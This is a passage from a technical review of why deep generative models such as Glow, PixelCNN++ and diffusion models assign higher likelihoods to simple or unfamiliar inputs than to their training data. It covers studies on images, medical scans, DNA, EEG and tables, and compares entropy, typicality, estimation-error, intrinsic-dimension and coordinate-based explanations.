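Subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model raised the AUROC to 0.931, and adding the weight penalty left it almost unchanged at 0.930. Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 images as stand-in outliers. An ensemble of five image classifiers did about as well, at 0.937, but it needs labeled training images.

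### X-rays and brain scans

Medical scans are closer to MNIST, because the area around the body is often black. *A versatile anomaly detection method for medical images* (Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2020) trained one Glow on 7,808 normal chest X-rays and a three-dimensional version on 250 normal brain CT scans. When likelihood was used to find abnormal scans, the AUROC was below 0.5 for every type of abnormality tested, in both kinds of scan.

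X-rays with more black pixels tended to have higher likelihoods. Children's X-rays also tended to score as especially normal, which Shibata and colleagues attribute mainly to their many black pixels. The black border therefore distorts the ranking of X-rays. But it explains the reversal only if abnormal X-rays have more black pixels than normal ones, and the correlation does not show that they do.

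The correction subtracts the log-likelihood of a second Glow trained on a roughly even mix of normal and abnormal scans. The AUROC was 0.783 for X-rays and 0.866 for brain scans, and the corrected score no longer showed a clear correlation with the share of black pixels. The brain result comes from only 33 normal and 33 abnormal scans, so it is uncertain by roughly ±0.09.

This comparison model learns from real outliers, unlike one trained on corrupted images. If both models were perfect, the ratio would rank scans as the optimal Neyman–Pearson test does. A hospital can use the method without labeling the mixed scans, but the mixture has to include the kinds of abnormality the hospital wants to find.

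### Bacterial DNA

DNA is a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Ren and colleagues trained a density model on ten genera of bacteria discovered before 2011 and used 60 genera discovered after 2016 as outliers. They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, about the length sequencing machines produce. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one letter at a time and predicts the next. It predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

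The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, and it depended heavily on GC content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC content, but unrelated ones can as well, so an unfamiliar fragment can get a high likelihood just because of its GC content.

Suppose a model has learned only that G and C each make up 30% of the letters, and A and T 20% each. Encoding a G or C then takes 1.74 bits, and an A or T takes 2.32. A fragment of about 250 letters with 70% GC content therefore takes 29 fewer bits than one with 50%, so the model assigns it a higher likelihood, whatever species it comes from.

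This advantage is much smaller than that of a black pixel, which took 0.1 bits in the earlier example, compared with 6 bits for a fabric pixel. That may be why GC content made the two groups overlap but did not reverse their order.

The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755. The gain was much smaller than on clothes and digits, partly because the original ranking was less distorted. The corrected score was roughly independent of GC content, so most of the remaining errors probably have another cause.

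One likely cause is that the new genera are closely related to the training genera and spread among them on the bacterial family tree, while digits and clothes have little in common. Across the 60 new genera, the ratio's AUROC correlated with genetic distance from the nearest training genus, with a coefficient of 0.570. The AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea*, at a distance of 0.293, but only 0.535 for *Lelliottia*, at 0.095.

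Distance explains only about a third of the variance, given a correlation of 0.570. An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.866 on *Lelliottia*, so the *Lelliottia* fragments contain differences that the ratio does not capture. The fragments are also short, which leaves less evidence to separate the groups. At two bits per letter, a fragment takes 500 bits, compared with about 2,300 for a garment image.

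Newer genome models are also sensitive to composition, though not always in the same direction. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) examined five and found that their scores reflected a sequence's A and T content. None distinguished sequences with correctly placed regulatory elements from sequences with those elements scrambled.

### Repeats and small molecules

Repetition can have a similar effect in proteins. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) studied ESM2, a model that predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. Many of the proteins with the highest approximate likelihoods contained repeated motifs. The model could predict a hidden amino acid from another copy of the motif, much as PixelCNN++ can predict a black pixel from its black neighbors.

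Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, trained a diffusion model on proteins bound to small molecules and held out seven protein families. Most of these families received low likelihoods. The one clear exception was the carbonic anhydrases, which received higher likelihoods than the training data. The molecules bound to them have markedly fewer atoms than those in the other sets, and the researchers attribute the high likelihoods to this simplicity.

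Adding 18 measurements of the diffusion model's path from each complex to noise gave an AUROC of 0.951 on this family. However, the classifier fits one density to familiar complexes and another to outliers, so unlike a likelihood threshold, it needs examples of outliers.

### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, August 2026) tested a flow-matching model on two hospital collections, TUAB and CAUEEG, each with more than 1,000 participants. Each input was two seconds long, with 19 channels and 100 readings per second per channel, or 3,800 values.

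The segments with the highest likelihoods were completely flat, and those with the lowest contained large electrical artifacts. A flat channel resembles an empty image background because each reading can be predicted from the one before it.

Bomatter and Gouk created outliers by altering normal test recordings, so each outlier had an unaltered counterpart. One alteration raised the sampling rate but kept the number of readings the same, which made the signal slower and smoother in the model's input. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood for the mildest and strongest versions of four alterations.

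| Alteration | TUAB, mildest | TUAB, strongest | CAUEEG, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling rate (125 to 200 Hz) | 0.369 | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Fast activity removed (above 45 to above 15 Hz) | 0.461 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Slow activity removed (below 2 to below 8 Hz) | 0.475 | 0.367 | 0.291 |
| Channels shuffled (10% to 100%) | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.879 |

Smoothing a recording raised its likelihood, and stronger smoothing raised it further. This is better evidence that smoothness raises likelihood than a comparison between digits and clothes, which differ in many ways. Removing slow activity also raised the likelihood. This weakens a signal without smoothing it, so low variance may contribute too, as in Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of photographs.

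By contrast, shuffling the channels lowered the likelihood. Each channel stayed as smooth as before, but neighboring electrodes no longer matched in the usual way. Changing the reference electrode, against which the voltages are measured, also lowered the likelihood, with AUROCs from 0.927 to 0.992 across the two collections.

The size of that last effect probably arises because the researchers subtracted the average of the 19 channels at every moment, so the channels in the training data always add up to zero. A density model can learn this rule very precisely, and recordings that use a different reference break it. Measuring against a single electrode makes that electrode's channel flat and easy to predict, but the likelihood still fell. An easily predicted part therefore does not guarantee a high likelihood if the rest of the input breaks a strict pattern.

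More training data made the likelihood worse at detecting recordings with the higher sampling rate, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. The failure also matters in practice. When half of the recordings had a sampling rate of 200 Hz, a separate classifier's accuracy at judging whether EEGs were medically normal fell from 80.5% to 67.5%, and a likelihood threshold would tend to accept those altered recordings. Testing the flow's noise, as in *The Signal in the Noise*, detected them with an AUROC of 0.989.

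### Tables of measurements

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested all 47 tables in ADBench, a public collection. For each table, they trained NICE, an early flow with a constant volume term, on half of the normal rows, then used it to separate the other half from the anomalies.

A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard for every detector. Kim and colleagues therefore call a failure counterintuitive only if it meets two conditions:

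- The share of comparison detectors with a higher AUROC than the density model exceeds a threshold β.
- The smallest lead among those better detectors exceeds a threshold γ.

No table met both conditions at any of the values tried, which ranged from 8/13 to 12/13 for β and from 0.3 to 0.6 for γ. The flow averaged an AUROC of 0.8575, compared with 0.8363 for the best of the 13 other detectors.

The flow scored below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset, where it got 0.4652. Seven detectors did better, one of them by 0.0002, and eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5. The best reached only 0.6315, so this dataset was difficult for all of them.

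The second condition is too strict, because one weak detector in the comparison can prevent a failure from counting as counterintuitive. In Ren and colleagues' test on clothes and digits, the ensemble score WAIC beat the likelihood by only 0.132, which is below the required 0.3. If WAIC were in the comparison, the criterion would not count even the best-known reversal.

The finding on tabular data doesn't depend on this flaw. Kim and colleagues also found that no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any tabular dataset. By comparison, the likelihood ratio beat the plain likelihood by 0.905 on images of clothes and digits.

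### Why tables rarely show the reversal

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of features. They start from the entropy argument of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If P is the distribution of normal data and Q that of the outliers, an accurate model gives outliers the higher average log-likelihood when

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P)

The earlier example of clothes and digits met this condition, with 1,728 bits saved by simplicity against 600 lost to unfamiliarity.

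Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a lower bound on the likelihood gap becomes more negative in proportion to the number of features. A simple model shows how this can affect the ranking. Suppose that every feature is an independent Gaussian and that outliers have the same means as normal data but 10% less variance. The AUROC of an exact density model is then:

| Number of features | AUROC |
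|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 784 | 0.07 |
| 3,072 | 0.002 |

The difference per feature is the same in every row. With few features, random variation mostly hides it, but over thousands of features it adds up to an almost complete reversal. Most tables in ADBench have fewer than 100 features.

Experiments on photographs partly support this explanation. Kim and colleagues reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained a flow on them. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. It stayed below 0.5, so using fewer dimensions weakened the reversal without removing it. When they swapped the datasets, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. More dimensions therefore strengthen the existing ranking, whether it is correct or reversed.

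Their other explanation is that columns in a table usually depend less on each other than neighboring pixels do. It is harder to predict income from age, for example, than to predict a pixel from a black neighbor. As an indirect measure of this dependence, they estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was 0.019 for MNIST and 0.004 for CIFAR-10, but between 0.389 and 0.810 for four example tables.

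Weak correlation may not be necessary, though. The flow also did well on photographs after a pretrained network converted them to 512 features, with an average AUROC of 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 version. Those features had an intrinsic dimension of about 23. The ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features was therefore only 0.045, much closer to that of raw photographs than to that of the example tables. What the features represent may matter more than how strongly they correlate. The comparison is imperfect because the anomalies in this test were not house numbers.

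The negative result also depends on which anomalies the tables contain. If the anomalies are mostly extreme or irregular values, likelihood should detect them even in high dimensions, just as it detects random noise in images. Kim and colleagues name an exception to their account, genomic tables with tens of thousands of similar and highly correlated columns, but they did not test raw data of this kind. A reversal also seems plausible in a table of readings from hundreds of related sensors if a fault freezes many of them at a normal value.

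## Is the background the cause, or one case of a wider preference for simple images?

The black background looks like an extreme case of density models' wider tendency to give high likelihoods to any image that is easy to predict, even an unfamiliar one. Researchers have offered several explanations for this tendency. They disagree mainly about whether a perfect model of clothing images would also give digits higher likelihoods than clothes.

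### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the reversal by noting that a dataset's average code length is its entropy plus its divergence from the model. The divergence adds bits for unfamiliar images, but an unfamiliar dataset can still take fewer bits than the training data if its entropy is low enough.

The Glow measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues put limits on both the entropy and the divergence. A Glow trained on digits encodes digits at 1.262 bits per dimension. No code can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy of digits is at most 1.262. The Glow trained on clothes needs 1.833 for the same digits, so the divergence is at least the difference, 0.571 bits per dimension or 448 bits per image. Even with this divergence, digits take 1.125 bits per dimension less than unseen clothes, which take 2.958. If the entropy of digits is at its upper limit, the divergence would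 have to be three times as large, about 1.70, for digits to take as many bits as clothes.

The identity also explains why the failure goes only one way. Images of clothes have higher entropy than images of digits and diverge more from a model of digits, so both terms lower their likelihood under that model.

A gap between averages does not guarantee that most individual digits outscore most garments. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem close this hole with Chebyshev's inequality. If a digit's log-likelihood exceeds a garment's by μ on average, and the difference has standard deviation σ, a random digit scores higher than a random garment with a probability of at least

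1 − σ²/μ²

Glow's average gap is 882 bits. Assuming a standard deviation of 500 bits, the probability is at least 68%, or about 96% if the differences are normally distributed.

Background pixels fit this account because they are a large part of why digits have low entropy. In the worked example, the 634 background pixels take up only 63 of the digit model's 663 bits. But any other predictable region would lower the entropy too.

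The identity is always true, which limits how much it can explain, and it does not account for the size of the divergence. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if a model matched the distribution of clothes perfectly and that distribution contained no digits, the divergence would be infinite and digits would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity. The actual figure is finite, so they accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem. Entropy is also a property of a whole dataset, so it does not directly explain why a sandal scores higher than a coat.

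### Typicality

The most probable single image may look nothing like a typical sample. If an image has 784 independent pixels, each black with probability 0.8 and white otherwise, the most probable image is all black. It has probability 0.8⁷⁸⁴ and takes about 252 bits to encode. Each white pixel makes an image four times less probable, which adds 2 bits. A typical sample has about 157 white pixels and takes about 566 bits, with a standard deviation of 22 bits.

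The all-black image is therefore the most probable image, but its code length is 14 standard deviations from the average. Samples almost never look like it because only one image is all black, while more than 2⁵⁶⁰ images have exactly 157 white pixels.

Choi and colleagues made an early version of this argument using a 784-dimensional Gaussian, whose samples nearly all lie about √784 = 28 from the densest point. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) noted a parallel with their own results. The all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on their model of clothing images, but the model never generated one.

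They call a batch of images typical if its average negative log-likelihood is close to the model's entropy. Their test works as follows:

1. Average the negative log-likelihoods of the training images to estimate the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out garments, and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
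4. Flag a new batch if its distance is larger, whether its likelihood is too low or too high.

The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged. It wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of garment batches.

| Model trained on clothes | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | NotMNIST letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | MNIST digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
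| PixelCNN | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | MNIST digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE | NotMNIST letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Batches of ten digits are easy to detect, but a classifier usually needs each image checked on its own. The PixelCNN result on letters shows a more serious problem. Letters and clothes had almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so no test based only on likelihood could separate them, however large the batch. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity explains how this can happen: the letters' low entropy and high divergence can add up to the same total as for clothes, and the typicality test measures only the total.

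Versions of the test that use a flow's noise vector z did poorly on digits. Nalisnick and colleagues measured how far z lay from the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate, and with Glow they flagged no digit batches. Choi and colleagues had found a likely reason. For small color photographs the shell has a radius of √3072 ≈ 55.4, but their Glow models put CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA at average radii between 42 and 54, so even the training distribution was off the shell.

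Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) give the best support for typicality in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN, so the reversal doesn't require a deep network. Flagging images whose likelihood was unusually high or low raised the AUROC to 0.76.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known source of images. They used a VAE as the source and trained a PixelCNN++ on 80,000 of its samples. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's code to zero before generating. These outliers had higher likelihoods than normal samples under both the VAE and the PixelCNN++, so a correct model can rank outliers above normal images. However, the VAE could, by design, have produced these outliers itself, and it is doubtful that the source of Fashion-MNIST could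 ever produce a handwritten 7.

### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) start from that doubt in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared a full PixelCNN with a local one.) Typicality can explain the reversal only if digits have a positive density under the true distribution of clothes. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it more reasonable that the two distributions do not overlap. If so, the true density of clothes is zero at every digit, and a model that assigns digits a high density is wrong.

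They add that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the example of black and white pixels, replacing one typical image with the all-black image gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify excluding the all-black image. A defender of typicality could answer that flagging the all-black image still causes almost no false alarms, and that this is what matters in a detector.

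Overlap would also have the odd consequence that a model could fit the data worse than the true distribution yet detect outliers better. Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples drawn from it. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA portraits better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. This makes overlap a less attractive assumption but does not rule it out.

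Zhang and colleagues argue that a tiny error in the model is enough to make outliers about as probable as normal images, if the outliers are few. The model can therefore be the cause even though models of clothes generate convincing clothes and never digits. Suppose a million normal images are equally probable and there are 100 possible outliers. Moving 0.01% of the probability to the outliers makes each of them about as probable as a normal image, but raises the average negative log-likelihood of normal images only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats.

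Glow's figures make the point far more strongly. If the entropy of digits is close to 989 bits, there are roughly 2⁹⁸⁹ digit images of the usual kind. The model of clothes gives each a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴³⁷, so all digits together get about

2⁹⁸⁹ × 2⁻¹⁴³⁷ = 2⁻⁴⁴⁸

The model would generate a digit about once in 2⁴⁴⁸ images. Ordinary training would do almost nothing to correct this, because moving so little probability back to clothing images would not measurably improve their likelihood.

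A model of clothes could give every digit the probability of an average garment, 2⁻²³¹⁹, using a total probability of only 2⁻¹³³⁰. The reverse error is impossible if the entropy of clothes is close to 2,319 bits. A model of digits that gave every garment the probability of an average digit, 2⁻⁹⁸⁹, would need a total of 2²³¹⁹ × 2⁻⁹⁸⁹ = 2¹³³⁰, and probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The same limit rules out this error for random noise, which has far more possible images than clothes do.

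The direction of the estimation error therefore depends on how simple the image is. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that textured patterns occupy more volume than smooth ones, because many more combinations of pixels form them. An empty background makes an image very smooth, since it fixes hundreds of pixels at one value.

Some experiments suggest that the error is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of chosen outliers, and it could still assign high likelihoods to normal images. Kamoi and Kobayashi reversed the ranking for two classes of clothes just by changing the distribution of the latent variable z. Tens of thousands of training images of clothes evidently barely constrain the density a model assigns to digits, so that density depends largely on the model's design.

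Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions are separate. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset gives every possible image some density. The uniform noise used to train flows doesn't have this effect, because it never moves a pixel past the next gray level. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of no overlap untestable, and a finite sample of clothing images cannot show whether it holds.

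Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. A flow trained on images of clothes gave notably lower likelihoods to its own generated images than to digits. The flow has no estimation error relative to the distribution of its own images, yet the reversal remains. It could still be wrong about real clothes, because any small probability it gives to digits is part of its own distribution by definition but may not be part of the real one.

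### Features that all images share

Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the error to what convolutional networks learn. Networks trained on any set of images learn that neighboring pixels tend to match. This knowledge accounts for most of the likelihood and is just as useful on unfamiliar images.

To test how well such local patterns account for a model's likelihoods, researchers compared each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighborhood and scored images by how common the differences were. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihoods from full Glow models. Small Glow models limited to patches of 8×8 pixels reached at least 0.95.

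Another experiment used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into amplitudes (how strong each frequency is) and phases (where the frequencies line up), to combine the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. Phases carry most of the recognizable shapes, so the mixed image looked more like the photograph that supplied them. But its likelihood correlated at more than 0.8 with that of the photograph that supplied the amplitudes, and at less than 0.05 with that of the other.

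If local patterns matter this much, the choice of training set should hardly change how a model ranks images. Rankings from Glow models trained on different sets of color photographs correlated at more than 0.96. The correlation was 0.85 between a Glow model trained on clothes and one trained on digits.

The AUROCs of Kamkari and colleagues show the same thing. Their flow trained on digits reached 1.000 against clothes, and their flow trained on clothes reached 0.073 against digits. Both flows scored digits above clothes, so the AUROCs differ because the labels "normal" and "outlier" were swapped. The two AUROCs add up to 1.073, where a score that ignored the training set would give exactly 1 and a perfect detector would give 2.

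Schirrmeister and colleagues then replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers. Trained on clothes, this version detected digits as outliers with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary version. The rankings from fully connected models of clothes and digits no longer matched, with a correlation of −0.2.

The fully connected Glow was also a much worse model of clothes, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. It may have detected digits partly because it predicted black backgrounds badly, which would shrink the advantage digits get from having more black pixels. Convolution can't be necessary for the reversal in general, because Wang and colleagues' Gaussian shows it without convolution. A Gaussian can learn from the data that neighboring pixels match, so the shared patterns may matter more than the architecture.

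A less drastic change kept the convolutions but used only the last scale's contribution to Glow's log-likelihood. Glow encodes an image at three scales, and the first two mostly capture local detail. The change raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929.

This explanation is close to the pixel-by-pixel account of the background, because black pixels next to other black pixels are the simplest local pattern in Fashion-MNIST, and images of digits contain more of this pattern than images of clothes do.

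### Fewer directions to vary in

Kamkari and colleagues use geometry to explain how a model can give digits a high density yet almost never generate one. Their explanation centers on local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change and remain plausible under the model. A digit should have few such directions, because changing a black background pixel usually makes the image implausible.

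They illustrate the effect with a model of points in three dimensions. It consists of two Gaussian clusters far apart. The normal cluster has a spread of σ in two directions and a tiny spread ε in the third. The outlier cluster has a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and contains only a small share δ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at the two centers is about

density at outliers / density at normal points ≈ δσ/ε

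With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.001, the outliers have 1,000 times the density but appear only once in 1,000 samples. Each further missing direction multiplies the density ratio by σ/ε. Images can differ by many dimensions, so outliers can have a much higher density and still account for a negligible share of the probability.

To estimate the dimension for a flow, Kamkari and colleagues measure how strongly the image changes as z moves in each direction, and count the directions in which the change exceeds a cutoff set using training images. Their detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its estimated dimension is low.

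| Model | Training set | Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| Flow | Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 |
| Flow | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Diffusion model | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.240 | 0.912 |

With the same flow, the complexity correction scored 0.939 on clothes and digits, and the ratio to a background model scored 0.666. Both methods made detection worse when the flow was trained on digits, but the dimension test did not.

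The AUROCs in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because a detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false alarm rate and the calculation uses the best one. A user without examples of outliers would not know which setting that is. Dimension is also hard to estimate reliably. No single cutoff worked well across datasets, and the estimator for diffusion models disagrees strongly with older ones, although detection depends only on how the estimates rank the images.

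Low dimension explains how high density and negligible probability can occur together, but not why a model trained on clothes assigns high density to digits. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with local patterns, as Schirrmeister and colleagues do. But Kamkari and colleagues disagree with the entropy and typicality accounts, which they say assume that digits and clothes overlap.

### Density depends on the scale of the pixels

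Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee outlier detection, because density depends on the coordinates. If a reversible change of coordinates spreads points apart by a factor of k, their density falls by the same factor. This can change how the images rank by density, even though no information is lost.

They prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For nearly any ranking of the inputs, some continuous and reversible change of coordinates makes the density follow that ranking. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

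One example uses single pixels. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels lie in a region of volume 1, while the black ones spread over a volume of 1,000, so both have a density of about 0.001. A perfect density model therefore rates the rare white pixels as just as normal as the black ones. It flags only a particular dark gray that has a density of 0.0001 and that a viewer would hardly notice.

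Applied to clothes and digits, the argument has a striking result. Suppose that a new brightness scale stretches the interval for black by a factor k and leaves all other gray levels alone. Every black pixel then adds log₂ k bits to an image's code length. A digit has about 242 more black pixels than a garment in the worked example, so it would lose Glow's 882-bit lead if

242 × log₂ k = 882, or k ≈ 12.5

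Treating black as 12.5 gray levels wide instead of one would therefore eliminate the average gap, even though the model would contain no new information about clothes.

This argument does not apply to PixelCNN++, which assigns probabilities to whole-number gray levels, because relabeling the levels leaves those probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proofs do not carry over directly to such models, although merging or splitting gray levels would have a similar effect. PixelCNN++ ranks digits above clothes as clearly as Glow does, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation. It also does not predict which way the ranking should fail.

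The argument does support likelihood ratios, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But the user then has to choose a comparison model, which means guessing what the outliers will look like.

### A preference for simple images in many networks

In April 2026, Lu and colleagues reported a preference for simple images in a much wider range of networks, and within a single dataset. They used six networks to rank the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density, then compared the rankings. PixelCNN++, Glow, iGPT (a transformer that predicts an image piece by piece) and a diffusion model are density models. The other two, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, only learn image features without labels.

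For the feature learners, Lu and colleagues estimated a density from how strongly the features react to small changes in the pixels. If σ₁, …, σ_r are the nonzero singular values of the matrix of these reactions, the main term is

log σ₁ + … + log σ_r

This has the same function as the volume term in a flow. The result may not be a true probability density, so the comparison uses only how the images rank.

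The table gives Spearman correlations with two measures of simplicity. One ranks images by JPEG size, smallest first, and the other ranks them by how little brightness changes between neighboring pixels.

| Network | Small JPEG file | Small brightness changes |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

All the correlations are positive, but their size depends a lot on the measure of simplicity. The networks in the table also tended to agree with each other. The diffusion model and PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.89, despite their different designs. Rao and Moyer found that rectified flows, a newer kind of continuous flow, also assign higher likelihood to simple images.

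DINOv2 was the exception. Its correlations with PixelCNN++, iGPT and the diffusion model were all between −0.07 and −0.02. Lu and colleagues suspect that enlarging the CIFAR-10 images for a network trained at high resolution disrupted its ranking. On larger ImageNet photographs of eagles, the correlations among DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model were 0.54 to 0.57, and their correlations with JPEG size were 0.51 to 0.66. These results fit that explanation, though they come from a single class of photographs.

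The preference might reflect a large number of simple images in the training data. To check, Lu and colleagues retrained three models on the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex. They then trained on just the lowest-density image, which was the same for all three models. They saved each model at two points in training. The table shows how closely each ranking matched that of the fully trained model.

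| Model | Most complex 10% | One complex image | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.48 |

Models trained only on complex images still assigned higher densities to simple ones. This is strong evidence that the preference for simple images does not come from how often they occur in training. Training on one complex photograph may be enough to produce the preference because the photograph still contains thousands of neighboring pixels that nearly match. After training on that photograph, PixelCNN++ ranked images mostly by their resemblance to it, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted the photograph's colors and textures.

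iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquire the preference for simple images through training, while Glow has part of it from the start because of its architecture. In the trained Glow, the volume term almost completely determines the order of the images. Its correlation with the full log-likelihood is 0.9975, compared with only 0.588 for log p(z), which may be why tests based on the radius of z missed so much.

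Lu and colleagues also tested the idea that low pixel variance explains the high likelihood of SVHN. Adding slight Gaussian noise to SVHN lowered its likelihood below CIFAR-10's, although its pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (They give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the small rise implies that 0.0064 is the standard deviation, or about 1.6 gray levels.) This rules out an explanation based on the variance of each pixel alone, but not one that includes correlations between pixels, since slight noise greatly increases the normally tiny differences between neighboring pixels.

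Lu and colleagues conclude that the reversal between datasets is only the most visible sign of a general preference for simple images, and they call its cause an open problem. Their image experiments used color photographs, so they provide only indirect evidence about black backgrounds.

### What the explanations predict for digits

Most of these explanations are compatible with the background account. Typicality and estimation error conflict with each other because they imply different values for the density of a digit image under the true distribution of clothing images. Coordinate dependence conflicts with the background account in one respect, because it implies that the advantage of a black pixel depends partly on how brightness is scaled.

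| Explanation | Role of the black background | Prediction for a model trained on clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Lowers the entropy of digits | Noise in a digit's background removes its advantage |
| Typicality | Makes digits more probable than typical clothes | Flagging unusually high likelihoods catches digits |
| Estimation error | Keeps the number of possible digits small | Training can lower digits' likelihood with little loss on clothes |
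| Shared features | Supplies the most common local pattern | Weakening the model's use of neighboring pixels improves the ranking |
| Intrinsic dimension | Removes directions in which a digit can vary | Digits have lower dimension than clothes |
| Coordinates | Depends on the width given to black | Rescaling brightness changes a flow's ranking but not PixelCNN++'s |

Filling the outline of a garment with one flat gray would separate the effect of the background from that of simplicity more directly, because it makes the image much simpler without changing the amount of background. Suppose that 80 pixels along the outline take 8 bits each, the other 312 foreground pixels take 0.5 bits each, and background pixels take 0.1 bit each, as before. The flat garment would then take about 835 bits, compared with 2,391 for a real garment and 1,263 for a digit. It would receive a higher likelihood than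 the digit despite having 242 fewer background pixels. If only the black background mattered, the flat garment would score about the same as a real one.

Existing results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow's layers also predict other uniform patches confidently, which supports a wider preference for simple images. But Umapathi and colleagues scored single-color images, which are all equally simple, and the likelihoods still differed enormously by color. Making a garment flat gray would probably raise its likelihood a great deal, but making the same area black would raise it more.
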